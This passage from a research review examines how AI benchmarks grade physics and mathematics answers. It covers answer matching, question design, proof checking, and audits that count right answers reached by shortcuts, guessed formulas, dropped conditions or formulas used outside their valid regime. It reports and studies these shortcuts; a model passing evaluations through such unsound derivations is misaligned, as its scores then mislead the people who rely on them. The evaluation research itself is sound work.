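A tight tolerance can also cause a better derivation to be marked wrong. Etminan (2016) reports a newer expression than the logarithmic formula, 5.35 ln(C/C₀). The newer expression agrees with the IPCC's value to within 1 percent for 1750 to 2011 but is about 10 percent higher at 2,000 ppm. If the answer key uses the logarithmic formula at that concentration, a solver that uses the newer expression is marked wrong.

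### How much a right answer tells

A right answer is still evidence of a sound derivation, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. Let p be the share of all derivations that are sound, h the share of sound derivations that reach the key, and q the share of unsound ones that reach it. Among responses with right answers, the share with a sound derivation is

ph / (ph + (1 − p)q).

The figures in this table use invented values of p and q and assume that h is 95 percent, since even a careful solver sometimes miscopies the last line.

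| Unsound derivations that reach the key (q) | Right answers that are sound, if p = 60% | Right answers that are sound, if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99% | 84% |
| 25% | 85% | 30% |
| 95% | 60% | 10% |

A value of 2 percent might suit a numerical answer with several digits, which an unsound derivation reaches only by luck. Blind guessing among four options gives 25 percent. At 95 percent, unsound derivations match the answer key as often as sound ones do, as they might for the escape radius, so a right answer doesn't change the probability that the derivation is sound. The last column could describe a very hard benchmark, where few derivations are sound and the same rate of lucky answers makes up much more of the score.

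Evidence suggests that q depends on the kind of answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares the correctness of answers with the validity of the reasoning, as judged by another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the two very rarely disagreed, which the paper attributes to the large number of possible answers. When models had to choose the better of two replies, a task with only two possible answers, they often chose correctly but gave a flawed critique.

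In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models 670 atmospheric science problems twice, once with four answer options and once with the options hidden, so that the model had to write a program to compute the answer. After correcting for guessing and removing problems with defective answer keys, they found that accuracy was still 12 to 27 percentage points higher with options. The options help partly because, in some responses, the model computes a wrong value, finds that it is not listed, and picks the nearest option.

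These findings concern averages over many problems, and q can be very different for a single problem. A benchmark could have an average q of 2 percent and include an escape-radius problem for which q is 95 percent. Asking for more digits makes a lucky guess less likely, but it doesn't help when a wrong theory yields the right formula.

### The case for scoring answers anyway

Answer matching is easy to run and gives the same mark every time. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, adds that it avoids the subjectivity and inconsistency of scoring steps. Ran, Ma and colleagues built AtmosCoder-Bench, which has 436 problems and 3,910 variants of them, and a program marks each answer against a fixed number. In the experiment with options, the team could re-mark the same computed answers at tolerances of 10 and 20 percent to check that strict marking had not caused the gap. Human graders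 would find it hard to repeat their marking at that scale.

The alternatives to scoring only the final answer have drawbacks. Roggeveen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *HARDMath2*, a benchmark of graduate applied mathematics, argue that a judge model adds noise because its grade depends on the choice of model and prompt, and that human grading with a rubric is slow. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, chose to grade final answers for similar reasons. Their benchmark has 71 research-level physics challenges, and an expert grading a derivation at that level has to verify every step, recognise valid alternatives and spot subtle gaps. Zhu and colleagues also warn that judge models can be unreliable, especially on material beyond the models' own ability.

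Answer matching also does not penalise an unfamiliar method, whereas a grader may wrongly fail one. Ren and colleagues provide what looks like a good example. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, looked for primes nearby, and multiplied runs of six until one gave the number. This derivation is sound, because every whole number factors into primes in only one way, so a matching product proves that the answer is right. Ren and colleagues classify it as a "hack" because it replaces the number theory that the problem was meant to test, and a grader with a fixed idea of the proper method would have failed it.

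A process-aware grader can check a derivation without requiring a particular one. The scoring rules of *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark based on theoretical physics research, require a derivation when the question asks for one but accept any valid derivation. They also do not penalize an intermediate error that the solver explicitly corrects. Ren and colleagues likewise say that a method is not a hack merely because it differs from the reference solution. Their treatment of the primes suggests that such a rule is harder to apply than to write, a difficulty that an answer matcher avoids because it checks only the final answer.

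The main argument for answer-only scoring is that question writers can make up for much of what it misses. This moves the work from marking to writing. Experts spent an average of more than 40 hours on each CritPt challenge, over 2,800 hours in all, but a server can now mark a new model's answers automatically.

### Better questions

A question writer can ask for a formula or a function instead of a number. The linear and logarithmic formulas agree at 285 ppm but are different functions of C. To compare two formulas, Roggeveen and colleagues give every variable a random value between one and two and check whether the results are close. With C = 1.8 and C₀ = 1.2, the linear formula is 23 percent too high, which is easy to detect. With 1.52 and 1.50 it is less than 1 percent too high, so the outcome depends on the draw and on what counts as close. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by having experts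 choose the test cases for functions, including edge cases. Asking for a formula exposes a wrong theory that agrees with the right one only at some values, but not Newtonian mechanics in the escape-radius problem, where both theories give the same formula.

Another fix is to require several quantities and give credit only if all are right, as CritPt does. This exposes errors that cancel. If the pendulum question also required the length of the first rod, the solver who got 4.74 seconds would have to answer 1.40 metres instead of 1.00. Requiring the heat capacity of the electrons as well as the Lorenz number would expose Drude's theory, and adding the bending of light would separate Newton from Einstein on the escape radius. The drawback is that requiring intermediate quantities nudges solvers towards one route. A solver who knows that the period is proportional to the square root of the length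 doesn't need the rod's actual length, but would have to work it out for the mark.

Fresh parameters, meaning new numbers in the same problem, expose coincidences such as Minerva's count of the non-cubes, and defeat memorised answers. An unsound derivation that reaches the correct answer by luck a quarter of the time will do so on two independent versions only about one time in sixteen. Ran, Zhang and colleagues had a model write programs to solve problems that it rarely got right, then took the programs that gave the correct answer and reran them with new numbers. Only about half still gave the correct answer. But fresh parameters don't expose an unsound method that gives the correct answer for every set of numbers. The pendulum derivation, for example, gives the correct answer for any two lengths, as long as the release angle is the same for both rods.

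A regime pair changes one condition so that the familiar formula holds in one version of a problem and fails in the other. Ran, Zhang and colleagues designed theirs for a scorer with a 5 percent tolerance, accepting a problem only if the familiar formula was within 2 percent of the correct answer in the first version and at least 15 percent away in the second. For carbon dioxide starting from 280 ppm, the final concentration must be below about 291 ppm in one version and above about 368 ppm in the other. A solver who always uses the familiar linear formula passes the first version and fails the second. A solver who always uses the logarithm passes both without considering which formula applies, and there is nothing wrong with that physics. In one of their training experiments, the team reran the same program on the easier version and gave full reward only if it solved both. A later section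 covers what such pairs have revealed about models.

The choice of condition matters. If both pendulum rods are released from 5 degrees in one version and from 90 degrees in the other, the small-angle derivation passes both times, because its errors cancel at 90 degrees. If only the longer rod is released from 5 degrees, the correct answer drops to 4.01 seconds, but the small-angle derivation still gives 4.74.

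Guess-resistant formats make the answer itself hard to hit by luck. Zhu and colleagues note that results in physics often come out as 0, 1/2 or π whatever the details of the system, so a model can guess them or reach them by a wrong path. In CritPt they ask for quantities that do depend on the details, and want them as decimals with several digits, large integers or complicated expressions. One answer, for the reliability of a small quantum error-detecting code with a gate error rate of p, is

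1 − (16p²/75) / (1 − 8p/5 + 64p²/75).

Nobody is likely to guess that. When a yes-or-no question is unavoidable, the question writers ask several related ones and require all the answers to be right. They also choose systems and quantities for which right and wrong reasoning give different results, so that a model should have to follow the intended reasoning to succeed. The format can't guarantee this, because it covers only the wrong paths that the writers and reviewers thought of.

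### Where better questions stop working

All these repairs put more of the derivation's consequences into the answer. But if two theories agree on everything the question asks, then a(d₁) = a(d₂) again, and the original argument applies to the longer answer too.

A rival explanation derives the logarithm in the forcing formula from the lapse rate, the rate at which air cools with height in the lower atmosphere. On this account, added carbon dioxide raises the level from which radiation escapes, and the rise in height is proportional to the logarithm of the concentration. Higher air is colder and radiates less, so the forcing is logarithmic too. Romps and colleagues argue that this explanation is wrong for carbon dioxide. But a solver who relies on it can still write ΔF = 5.35 ln(C/C₀), and will pass whether the required answer is symbolic or numerical, both at 291 and 368 ppm and at new concentrations.

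The two explanations give different predictions if the lapse rate changes. In the lapse-rate theory, forcing is proportional to the lapse rate, so an atmosphere with the same temperature at every height should produce none. Romps and colleagues calculated the forcing for such an atmosphere above a warmer surface and still found the logarithmic dependence. A question about this imaginary atmosphere would therefore separate the two explanations, but only a writer who already knew of the rival theory would think to ask it, and it tests a different problem from the original one. A grader who wants to know how a solver reached the formula for the real atmosphere should look at the derivation.

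### What a proof checker certifies

Formal proof checking examines the derivation. The solver writes the argument in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier steps and stated premises under fixed rules of logic. The impossibility argument does not apply here, since two proofs of the same result can receive different verdicts. The checker is also as repeatable as an answer matcher and accepts any valid proof, two advantages that usually trade off against each other.

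A proof checker verifies only that the conclusion follows from the premises. From the premise ΔF = 5.35(C − C₀)/C₀, it follows that doubling the concentration gives a forcing of 5.35 W/m². A checker will accept that proof, and should, because the logic is correct, but the premise is physically false for a doubling of carbon dioxide in the Earth's atmosphere. Likewise, the algebra from ½mc² = GMm/r to r = 2GM/c² is correct.

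Formalisation can catch a formula used outside its regime of validity if someone writes that regime into the premises. If the linear formula requires C to be at most 4 percent above C₀, a solver who applies it to a doubling has to prove that 2C₀ is at most 1.04C₀, and the checker rejects the attempt. But the checker cannot detect that the 4 percent limit is wrong, or that the condition was left out of the premises.

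Romps and colleagues' explanation for the logarithm depends on five physical properties. One is that the forcing comes mainly from a single band of infrared wavelengths, around 15 microns. Another is that absorption strengths within this band are spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale, over about six powers of ten. A proof checker could confirm that the five properties together imply a logarithmic forcing, but not that carbon dioxide has them. To test that, they used a database of carbon dioxide's spectral lines and a detailed model of radiation in the atmosphere, and found that the properties hold from about 4 to 4,096 ppm. At higher concentrations other bands contribute substantially, so the first property fails, but a proof that assumes it would still pass the checker.

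## Audits of correct benchmark answers

A model can reach the correct answer from a false premise, but the arguments so far do not show how often this happens. Several teams have tried to find out by reading models' solutions to ordinary benchmark problems and counting the correct answers reached by bad reasoning. Their figures range from none of the correct answers to more than two thirds, largely because the teams counted different things.

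### Shortcuts on hard science problems

Ren and colleagues collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition and research-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for solution hacking, their term for reaching the right answer with a shortcut that replaces, at an essential step, the reasoning the problem tests. They judged each case by whether the shortcut replaces the tested step or only an incidental one, whether it bypasses the tested ability or exercises it by an unusual route, and whether the reasoning establishes the answer or only shows that a candidate fits some of the conditions.

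Guessing a candidate and checking it can pass in one solution and fail in another. One model, asked to identify a metal salt, used the data to relate the mass of the metal to the mass of the rest of the compound. It then tried iron and used the relation to rule out the alternatives, which is legitimate. Another model, given a different salt, recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that metal makes up 81 percent of its mass, and stopped. This is a shortcut because the model never calculated the percentages for thallium carbonate (87 percent) or thallium nitrate (77 percent). Approximations pass if the solver states and justifies them and the task permits them. Silently dropping a stated condition and solving the easier problem is a shortcut.

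Three judge models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did most of the reading. They see the problem and the solution but not the answer key. A solution counts as a shortcut if at least two judges flag it. No model votes on its own solutions, so those count as shortcuts only if both other judges flag them.

To check this panel, 21 experts labelled 300 solutions, with one expert per solution. The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4 percent of solutions. It missed 40 of the 103 shortcuts the experts confirmed and flagged 32 of the 190 solutions they passed. In physics, it agreed with them on 81.6 percent of solutions and caught 58 percent of the shortcuts.

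Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel missed more shortcuts than it falsely flagged. This is weak evidence, since they deliberately filled the sample with suspected shortcuts, which gave the panel more to miss. Their second argument is better, because it corrects for the make-up of the sample, using an earlier single judge. This correction raised the estimate for physics from about 13 to about 22 percent for three of the models. But the expert labels cover right and wrong answers together, so neither argument shows that the panel undercounts shortcuts among right answers alone.

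Here are the results for five of the eleven models:

| Model | Accuracy | Right answers judged shortcuts | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

Derivation-adjusted accuracy counts only correct answers reached without a shortcut. GPT-5.5 answers 481 of every 1,000 problems correctly, but the panel judges 21 percent of those solutions, or 101, to be shortcuts, which leaves 380. The adjustment moves GPT-5.5 from first to third among the eleven models, behind Kimi-K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's low shortcut rate may be partly due to the voting rule, which requires both of two judges to flag a Gemini solution but only two of three to flag one from GPT-5.5.

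Shortcuts were rare on easy problems. The panel flagged 2.2 percent of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3 percent at competition level and 37.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions written by experts. The physics figures were 2.0, 15.9 and 26.9 percent. These are shares of all solutions, including those with wrong answers. Part of the rise comes from weaker models, which attempted only the harder sets. Most of it remains when only the strongest version from each family of models is counted, with overall figures of 2.2, 16.1 and 26.3 percent.

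The form of the answer also seems to matter. PHYBench, a physics benchmark whose answers are formulas, is among the hardest sets but had a rate of 16 percent, compared with 42 percent for the mathematics questions in HLE. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model can guess and check an integer more easily than a formula.

Newer models do not always take fewer shortcuts. The shortcut rate fell between successive versions from 49.5 to 37.0 percent for GPT and from 20.7 to 13.4 percent for Gemini. Claude Opus's rate fell from 50.3 to 20.4 percent, then rose to 35.2 percent with version 4.8.

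### Shortcuts in physics

Of the 139 physics shortcuts, 65.5 percent were formula guessing, in which the model writes down a formula from memory, plausibility or units, then checks it or fits its constants without deriving it. Another 18.7 percent fell into a residual category that includes problem substitution, in which the model drops a stated condition or an essential physical feature and solves the remaining problem. The categories are rough, since an expert and the earlier single judge agreed on the type of shortcut less than half the time when both flagged a solution.

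One of the physics problems asks for the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose natural length is zero. The model's derivation stalled at the tension. It then wrote that it remembered the answer was a parabola and added a two-line justification. The answer is correct, and the missing derivation is short. If s is the fraction of the rope's mass that lies before a given point, the tension there is proportional to the rate at which position changes with s, because the rope's natural length is zero. The weight per unit of s is constant, so the vertical part of the tension changes at a constant rate with s while the horizontal part stays the same. Horizontal position is therefore linear in s and height is quadratic, so the rope forms a parabola.

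The model recalled a true result about the right kind of rope, so this is not a wrong-regime derivation. A solver could also reach "parabola" through the wrong theory, by ignoring the rope's elasticity and using the shallow-chain approximation even though the rope sags deeply. A chain that cannot stretch hangs in a catenary, which is close to a parabola when the chain sags only slightly.

Few physics shortcuts lead to right answers. In a later experiment with the three models on the panel, shortcuts made up 10.1 percent of physics solutions but only 5.2 percent of right physics answers. Ren and colleagues describe these as their three strongest models, though GPT-5.2 answered only 19.6 percent of the main set correctly. The experiment had 1,008 solutions across three subjects, so the 5.2 percent represents fewer than fifteen solutions.

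The figure is low mainly because guessed formulas are usually wrong. About one in seven of the physics shortcuts led to a right answer, compared with about one in three in mathematics.

The true rate of wrong-regime derivations could be well above or below 5.2 percent, because the audit did not measure them directly. The judges' instructions exempt honest errors. A solver who sincerely applies the small-angle formula to a pendulum released from 90 degrees could pass for making an honest error or fail for dropping a stated condition. The judge also has to detect the problem. According to Ren and colleagues, catching many of the physics shortcuts it misses would require redoing the expert's work, such as checking a law's premises. In the other direction, some of its false alarms were standard approximations that it misclassified as problem substitution. The count also includes sound derivations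 by an unintended method, as in the search for six consecutive primes.

### What happened when the prompt forbade shortcuts

Ren and colleagues used four prompts to test whether models could have derived the answers they reached by shortcuts. If they could, forbidding the shortcuts should lower their scores only slightly. The strictest prompt told the model to begin by naming the principle it would use, mark each key step as derived or guessed, and declare that it could not solve the problem if any key step was a guess.

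With that prompt, the share of solutions using shortcuts fell from 22.3 to 6.9 percent, and accuracy fell from 41.5 to 33.3 percent. The models declined to answer 22.5 percent of the time. Derivation-adjusted accuracy fell less, from 34.7 to 31.3 percent. A milder prompt that only listed the forbidden shortcuts lowered accuracy to 38.3 percent and left derivation-adjusted accuracy almost unchanged at 34.8 percent. Ren and colleagues conclude that most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts.

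This is plausible, but the same expert labels shaped both the prompts and the judge, so a model told to avoid what the judge checks for may partly learn to write in a way the judge accepts. Physics is an exception to the general result. The strictest prompt lowered accuracy there from 28.1 to 21.2 percent and derivation-adjusted accuracy from 26.7 to 20.9 percent, so most of the lost answers were ones the judge had marked as sound. On competition mathematics, one of the other prompts raised derivation-adjusted accuracy from 51.9 to 56.2 percent, which suggests that models sometimes take a shortcut when they could have done the derivation.

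### Six kinds of false positive in mathematics

A stricter standard gives higher rates. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a small model, Qwen3-4B, after training it with rewards for right final answers. It wrote four solutions to each of 170 mathematics problems, mostly from competitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of ways in which a bad solution can end in a right answer, and four human annotators then read the solutions and revised the list. Of 403 right answers, they judged 152, or 38 percent, to be unsound. The published taxonomy covers 131 cases:

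| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing a few values and declaring a rule | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Confused working, then the right result from nowhere | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
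| Irrelevant errors | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

Neglected preconditions and unverified assumptions come closest to wrong-regime reasoning, and together they make up 52 of the 131 cases. But these two types mostly cover failures to check a condition that holds, whereas in a wrong-regime derivation the condition is false. In the example of dividing by x, the solution is x = 2, so the division was valid and the solver only failed to justify it. Some of the unverified assumptions are probably wrong-regime cases, because the annotation guide includes theorems applied to the wrong object, such as a property of quadrilaterals used on a hexagon, where the result happens to hold anyway. The published counts do not list these cases separately.

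One of the false positives has the structure of the pendulum example. Each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2, and reflects it in the y-axis. The problem gives the point's position after six rounds, (−7, −1), and asks where it started. The model worked backwards but counted each of the three moves as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Its answer was still correct because every two rounds return a point to where it was. If the process took three rounds to do this, the answer would have been wrong.

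Miracle steps may come from memory. Mang and colleagues had the model answer without working and checked its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83 percent of the problems with miracle steps and 63 percent of those with other false positives. They call this only a correlation, since easily guessed answers would produce the same pattern.

They then gave 32 problems to four leading models of 2025 and had people read the responses. Among the correct answers, the readers judged the reasoning unsound in 4 of 29 for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. These rates, from 14 to 48 percent, do not apply to ordinary use, because the team had picked problems that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts but never by sound reasoning. Each problem was therefore known to be answerable by unsound reasoning.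 Each model had only one attempt per problem, and o4-mini's working was often too brief to assess.

The mistakes on this set vary in seriousness. One problem asks how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. Exactly one pair does, a = 1/2 and b = 1. Claude 4 Sonnet found the pair by trial, tried a few others without success, and declared it the only one without giving the main argument, a proof that no other pair works. GPT-5 made the less serious mistake of not checking for a zero denominator while simplifying. Both solutions count as false positives.

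An earlier study, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), used a more lenient standard. Annotators looked for skipped reasoning, miscalculations, misunderstood concepts and logical errors, including misapplied theorems and unjustified assumptions, but could ignore slips that did not affect the answer. One model was asked to maximise |a| + |b| + |c| for a quadratic ax² + bx + c that stays between −1 and 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. It assumed that the best quadratic takes the values 1, −1 and 1 at x = 0, ½ and 1, and got the correct answer, 17, but never showed that no other quadratic does better. False positives were more common on harder problems, as Ren and colleagues also found. Generating up to 256 solutions and choosing the best did not eliminate them. The study tested open models from 2024, before long written reasoning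 became common.

### Physics answers wrongly marked wrong

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), a team led from Yale, looked for physics answers that got too little credit, whereas the audits above look for answers that got too much. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, they ran GPT-5.6-Sol on four benchmarks and sent 250 rejected answers to physicists. The reviewers attributed 143 rejections to the question or its key, 95 to the grading program, and 12 (4.8 percent) to the model. One program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

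Two reviewers read 196 of the answers and disagreed on 56 (29 percent). Most of those disagreements were about whether the error came from the answer key or the grader. Only 22 involved the possibility that the model was at fault, so the main finding is more reliable than the overall disagreement rate suggests.

The team also audited two further benchmarks, and corrected scores rose on all six:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6-Sol before | GPT-5.6-Sol after |
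|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE, physics questions | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The "after" scores use fewer questions, which matters a lot on HLE. The team dropped 86 of 202 questions there as defective, and the model had failed all 86 in the audit run. Dropping them could by itself raise a score of 47.3 percent to as much as 82 percent. On PHYBench the team dropped only 13 of 100 questions, so most of the rise comes from better grading. Before anyone had repaired a question, the model scored 82.6 percent on the 56 CritPt challenges audited. The reviewers had to derive their own answers to those challenges because the official ones are not public.

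These results do not show that false positives are rare. On PHYBench, HLE, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, reviewers saw a question only if the original grader had rejected every attempt at it (up to five attempts on the first two, one on the others). They did not review the other 252 questions, on which the grader had accepted an answer. On CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, experts reviewed every question in the audited set, but a response still counted as correct if its final answer was right.

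Such an audit can miss wrong answers that match a faulty key. One UGPhysics question is whether a particle pulled back towards its equilibrium position against a resistance can ever get there sooner if the resistance is below a certain value, apparently the critical one. The key's answer is no, which seems to come from the textbook rule that critical damping is fastest. But that rule is about settling without overshoot. With less resistance, the particle can overshoot, and so pass through equilibrium sooner. GPT-5.6-Sol correctly answered yes, and the grader rejected its answer. If a model had applied the rule outside its scope, its answer would have matched the key and escaped review.

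Faulty keys also affect audits of right answers. If a key is wrong, an answer that matches it cannot come from a sound derivation. Ren and colleagues took many of their problems from HLE and used its keys to decide which answers were correct. Their experts found about 3 percent of sampled problems defective. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports faulty reference answers for 16 of the 99 HLE physics questions its reviewers examined closely. Ansari and colleagues dropped 86 of 202 questions, but they excluded ambiguous and incomplete questions as well as those with wrong keys, which partly explains why their share is higher.

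Ansari and colleagues also examined 45 questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol still gave an accepted answer in fewer than two of four attempts after the corrections. One recurring fault was applying a valid result outside its scope. When a projectile explodes in mid-air, the fragments' centre of mass stays on the original path until the first one lands. In one problem, all four attempts used this result to relate the places where the fragments land. But the fragments can land at different times, so their landing places do not give the centre of mass at any single moment. In a second problem, three attempts copied a minus sign from a paper's calculation of a related but different quantity.

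These answers are wrong, so they are not false positives, but they show that a strong 2026 model can use a principle without checking whether it applies. In a common textbook version of the projectile problem, the explosion pushes the fragments only horizontally over level ground, so they land at the same time. The same argument would be valid in that version, and a grader could correct only the missing check.

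### Why the rates differ

The audits give these rates of bad reasoning among right answers:

| Audit | Problems and models | What counts as bad | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewkowycz and colleagues | School mathematics, a 2022 model | Incomplete or incorrect reasoning | 8% |
| Ren and colleagues | Hard science problems, eleven models | A shortcut at the tested step | 8–44% |
| Ren and colleagues | Hard physics only, three models | A shortcut at the tested step | 5% |
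| Mang and colleagues | Mostly competition mathematics, a small model | Any flaw in the reasoning | 38% |
| Mang and colleagues | 32 selected problems, four models of 2025 | Any flaw in the reasoning | 14–48% |

Much of the variation in reported rates comes from how each study defines a flaw. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a group of models looked for defects in solutions to the 2026 AIME, an American school competition. They found an average of 0.99 defects per solution with a right answer, almost six times the average of 0.17 that they considered fatal. In the taxonomy of Mang and colleagues, neglected preconditions and irrelevant errors make up 49 of 131 cases, and a more lenient reader might excuse most of those 49. The highest rates come from *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), which counts a right answer as flawed if its reasoning scores below 0.8 for quality. By that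 measure, which depends on the chosen threshold, 50 to 69 percent of right answers from three small models were flawed.

Shortcuts also differ from errors. Ren and colleagues ran a conventional step checker on 226 correct answers from their study. It flagged local slips in 53 percent of the solutions without shortcuts. It passed 15 percent of the solutions with shortcuts, since a guess followed by correct arithmetic may contain no false step.

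The rate is also higher on harder problems, as Bayes' rule predicts when fewer derivations are sound. The same is true for weaker models on a fixed set of problems. GPT-4.1 had the lowest accuracy of the eleven models and the highest share of shortcuts.

The way a team selects solutions can determine in advance what share of those with right answers contain errors. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) assembled 159 solutions with right answers, 83 of which (52 percent) contain a wrong step. They built this set to test automatic evaluators, so the percentage doesn't measure how often models make such errors. Selection also affects the rate for the 32 problems that Mang and colleagues chose, but to a lesser degree.

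The choice of judge affects the count about as much as the definition does. Given the same prompt and the same 300 solutions, Gemini flagged 26.4 percent as shortcuts, Claude 25.8 percent and GPT-5.2 46.4 percent. Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for their larger counts and report an F1 score of 0.90 for its recognition of sound solutions (F1 combines how many cases a judge finds with how many of its verdicts are right). By their figures, it flagged 295 of the 304 solutions that people had judged unsound, but also 93 that people had accepted, so about a quarter of its flags were doubtful. Gemini overcounts, while the panel that Ren and colleagues used probably undercounts.

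The 5 percent from Ren and colleagues is the most relevant figure for physics, but it comes from a handful of solutions, three models and a judge that misses many shortcuts. The 38 percent comes from a small model's mathematics, so using it for physics instead would be a mistake.

### Whether anyone has counted wrong theories behind right answers

No audit published by early December 2026 appears to separately count correct answers derived from a theory that doesn't apply in the problem's regime. Several physics benchmarks have a suitable category but use it only for failures. Xu and colleagues developed their physical-law error label to describe failed solutions in which a model picks an inappropriate principle or applies a law "outside its valid conditions". *Physics-R1* (2026) classifies 100 physics answers, all of which had been marked wrong or partly wrong.

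One grading rule prevents *PRL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on physics research, from counting right answers reached with the wrong theory. Its judge assigns each part of a solution a single label, and one label covers an inappropriate choice of theory or formula. But a correct part must be labeled "Correct", so the results don't record that a right answer came from the wrong theory, even if the judge detects it.

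Ran, Zhang and colleagues directly study the use of formulas where they don't apply, but they count wrong answers close to the value the inapplicable formula would give. Leading models that reason before answering were right 97 to 99 percent of the time on these problems. This leaves little room for misuse that changes the answer, but the count would not include misuse that leaves it correct. A later section uses 237 labelled physics solutions to test whether graders notice bad reasoning.

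The closest count comes from logic, where a program can certify which method applies. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tests language models on whether a statement follows from a set of rules. Under the "sceptical" convention, a statement follows if it is true in every "stable model", which is a self-consistent set of conclusions that the rules support. Some sets of rules have no stable model, so every statement follows trivially and the correct answer is yes. A language model can miss this and still answer yes by applying the rules one after another, as if they were an ordinary set.

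The audit counts a right answer as earned only if the written reasoning includes the fact that there is no stable model. Nearly all the right answers from three leading models were earned. A Qwen model earned 1 of its 23, and Llama 3 earned none of its 25. The audit then used the credulous convention, under which a statement follows if at least one stable model contains it. With no stable models, the answer under this convention is no, and applying the rules in order gives the wrong result. The two weaker models gave far fewer right answers after this change.

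## Experiments that change the regime or the reward

An experiment can change one condition in a problem, or one part of a model's training, and measure the effect, while an audit can only count the bad reasoning that turns up. Ran and colleagues, who built the regime pairs described earlier, moved problems across the boundary of a formula's regime of validity, then trained small models on the same problems under different rewards.

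### One problem in four versions

The study covers 72 mechanisms from atmospheric science and neighbouring fields. For each one, the team used textbooks or research papers to find a standard formula, the limit of its validity, and the formula that replaces it beyond that limit.

One mechanism is the speed at which a small particle settles through air. Stokes' law balances the particle's weight against the drag of the air and gives

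v = ρgd²/18μ,

where ρ is the particle's density, d its diameter, g the acceleration due to gravity and μ the viscosity of air. The drag term treats air as a continuous fluid. At sea level, though, an air molecule travels a distance λ of about 0.07 micrometres between collisions, and a particle not much bigger than that meets less drag than a continuous fluid would exert. It therefore falls faster. The Cunningham correction, with one common set of constants, multiplies v by

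C = 1 + (2λ/d)(1.257 + 0.4e^(−0.55d/λ)).

The factor C is about 1.02 for a particle 10 micrometres across and about 1.7 for one a quarter of a micrometre across.

The inside and outside versions of a problem are a regime pair. Here they differ in the size of the particle, and the standard formula holds only in the inside version. In one outside problem, Stokes' law gives 4.16 micrometres per second, but the correct answer is 7.16. The "given" version adds a sentence stating the correct formula to the outside problem. The "flag" version adds only a warning that the standard treatment does not hold. Every version supplies all the quantities needed for the correction, so the model cannot identify the outside version from extra data. The model answers by writing a program, which the scorer runs.

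Some of the errors are much larger. Collisions between molecules normally set the width of a spectral line, which makes the width proportional to pressure. At low pressure, the molecules' motion sets the width instead, and in one problem the standard formula gives 0.415 MHz when the correct width is 18.0 MHz. In both examples, the choice is between an approximation and its correction within the same body of physics, so the study is a better test of whether models use a formula only where it applies than of whether they can choose between theories as different as Newton's and Einstein's.

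### Accuracy on the two sides of the boundary

The team tested 16 configurations of open models, running most models once with "thinking" on (reasoning at length before answering) and once with it off. Every configuration scored 13 to 57 percentage points lower on the outside versions. With thinking off, DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 28 points. On nearly the same set of mechanisms, also with thinking off, GPT-5.5 lost 12 points, GPT-5.4 lost 20 and MiniMax-M3 lost 32.

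Depending on the open-model configuration, 32 to 69 percent of wrong outside answers were within 2 percent of the value given by the standard formula, which does not apply there. An unrelated mistake would rarely come so close, so this is good evidence that the models misused the formula. For DeepSeek the share was 46 percent, so more than half of its wrong outside answers had other causes.

A wider gap does not always mean a worse model, because a model that also fails the inside versions has little accuracy to lose. Thinking widened the gap for Qwen3-8B from 31 to 53 points. It also widened the gap on a separate set of textbook problems, even though it raised the same model's accuracy from 27 to 54 percent on the originals and from 9 to 29 percent on versions altered so that the standard method fails.

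Any change to a familiar problem might confuse a model, even if the standard formula still applies. The team therefore also altered textbook problems in ways that left the standard method valid. Accuracy fell 12.7 points further (95 percent interval 4.4 to 21.3) on 54 problems where the change made the method invalid than on these controls. So the change of regime matters in itself, though apparently less than the results on the 72 mechanisms suggest. Only one of the 16 configurations met the team's preset criterion for a clear deficit on both sets of problems.

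Stating the correct formula removed most of the loss. Accuracy on the "given" versions ranged from 8 points below inside accuracy to 14 points above it. The warning alone recovered 0.7 to 8.4 points. Ran and colleagues conclude that a model needs access to the right formula, and that recognising the problem is not enough.

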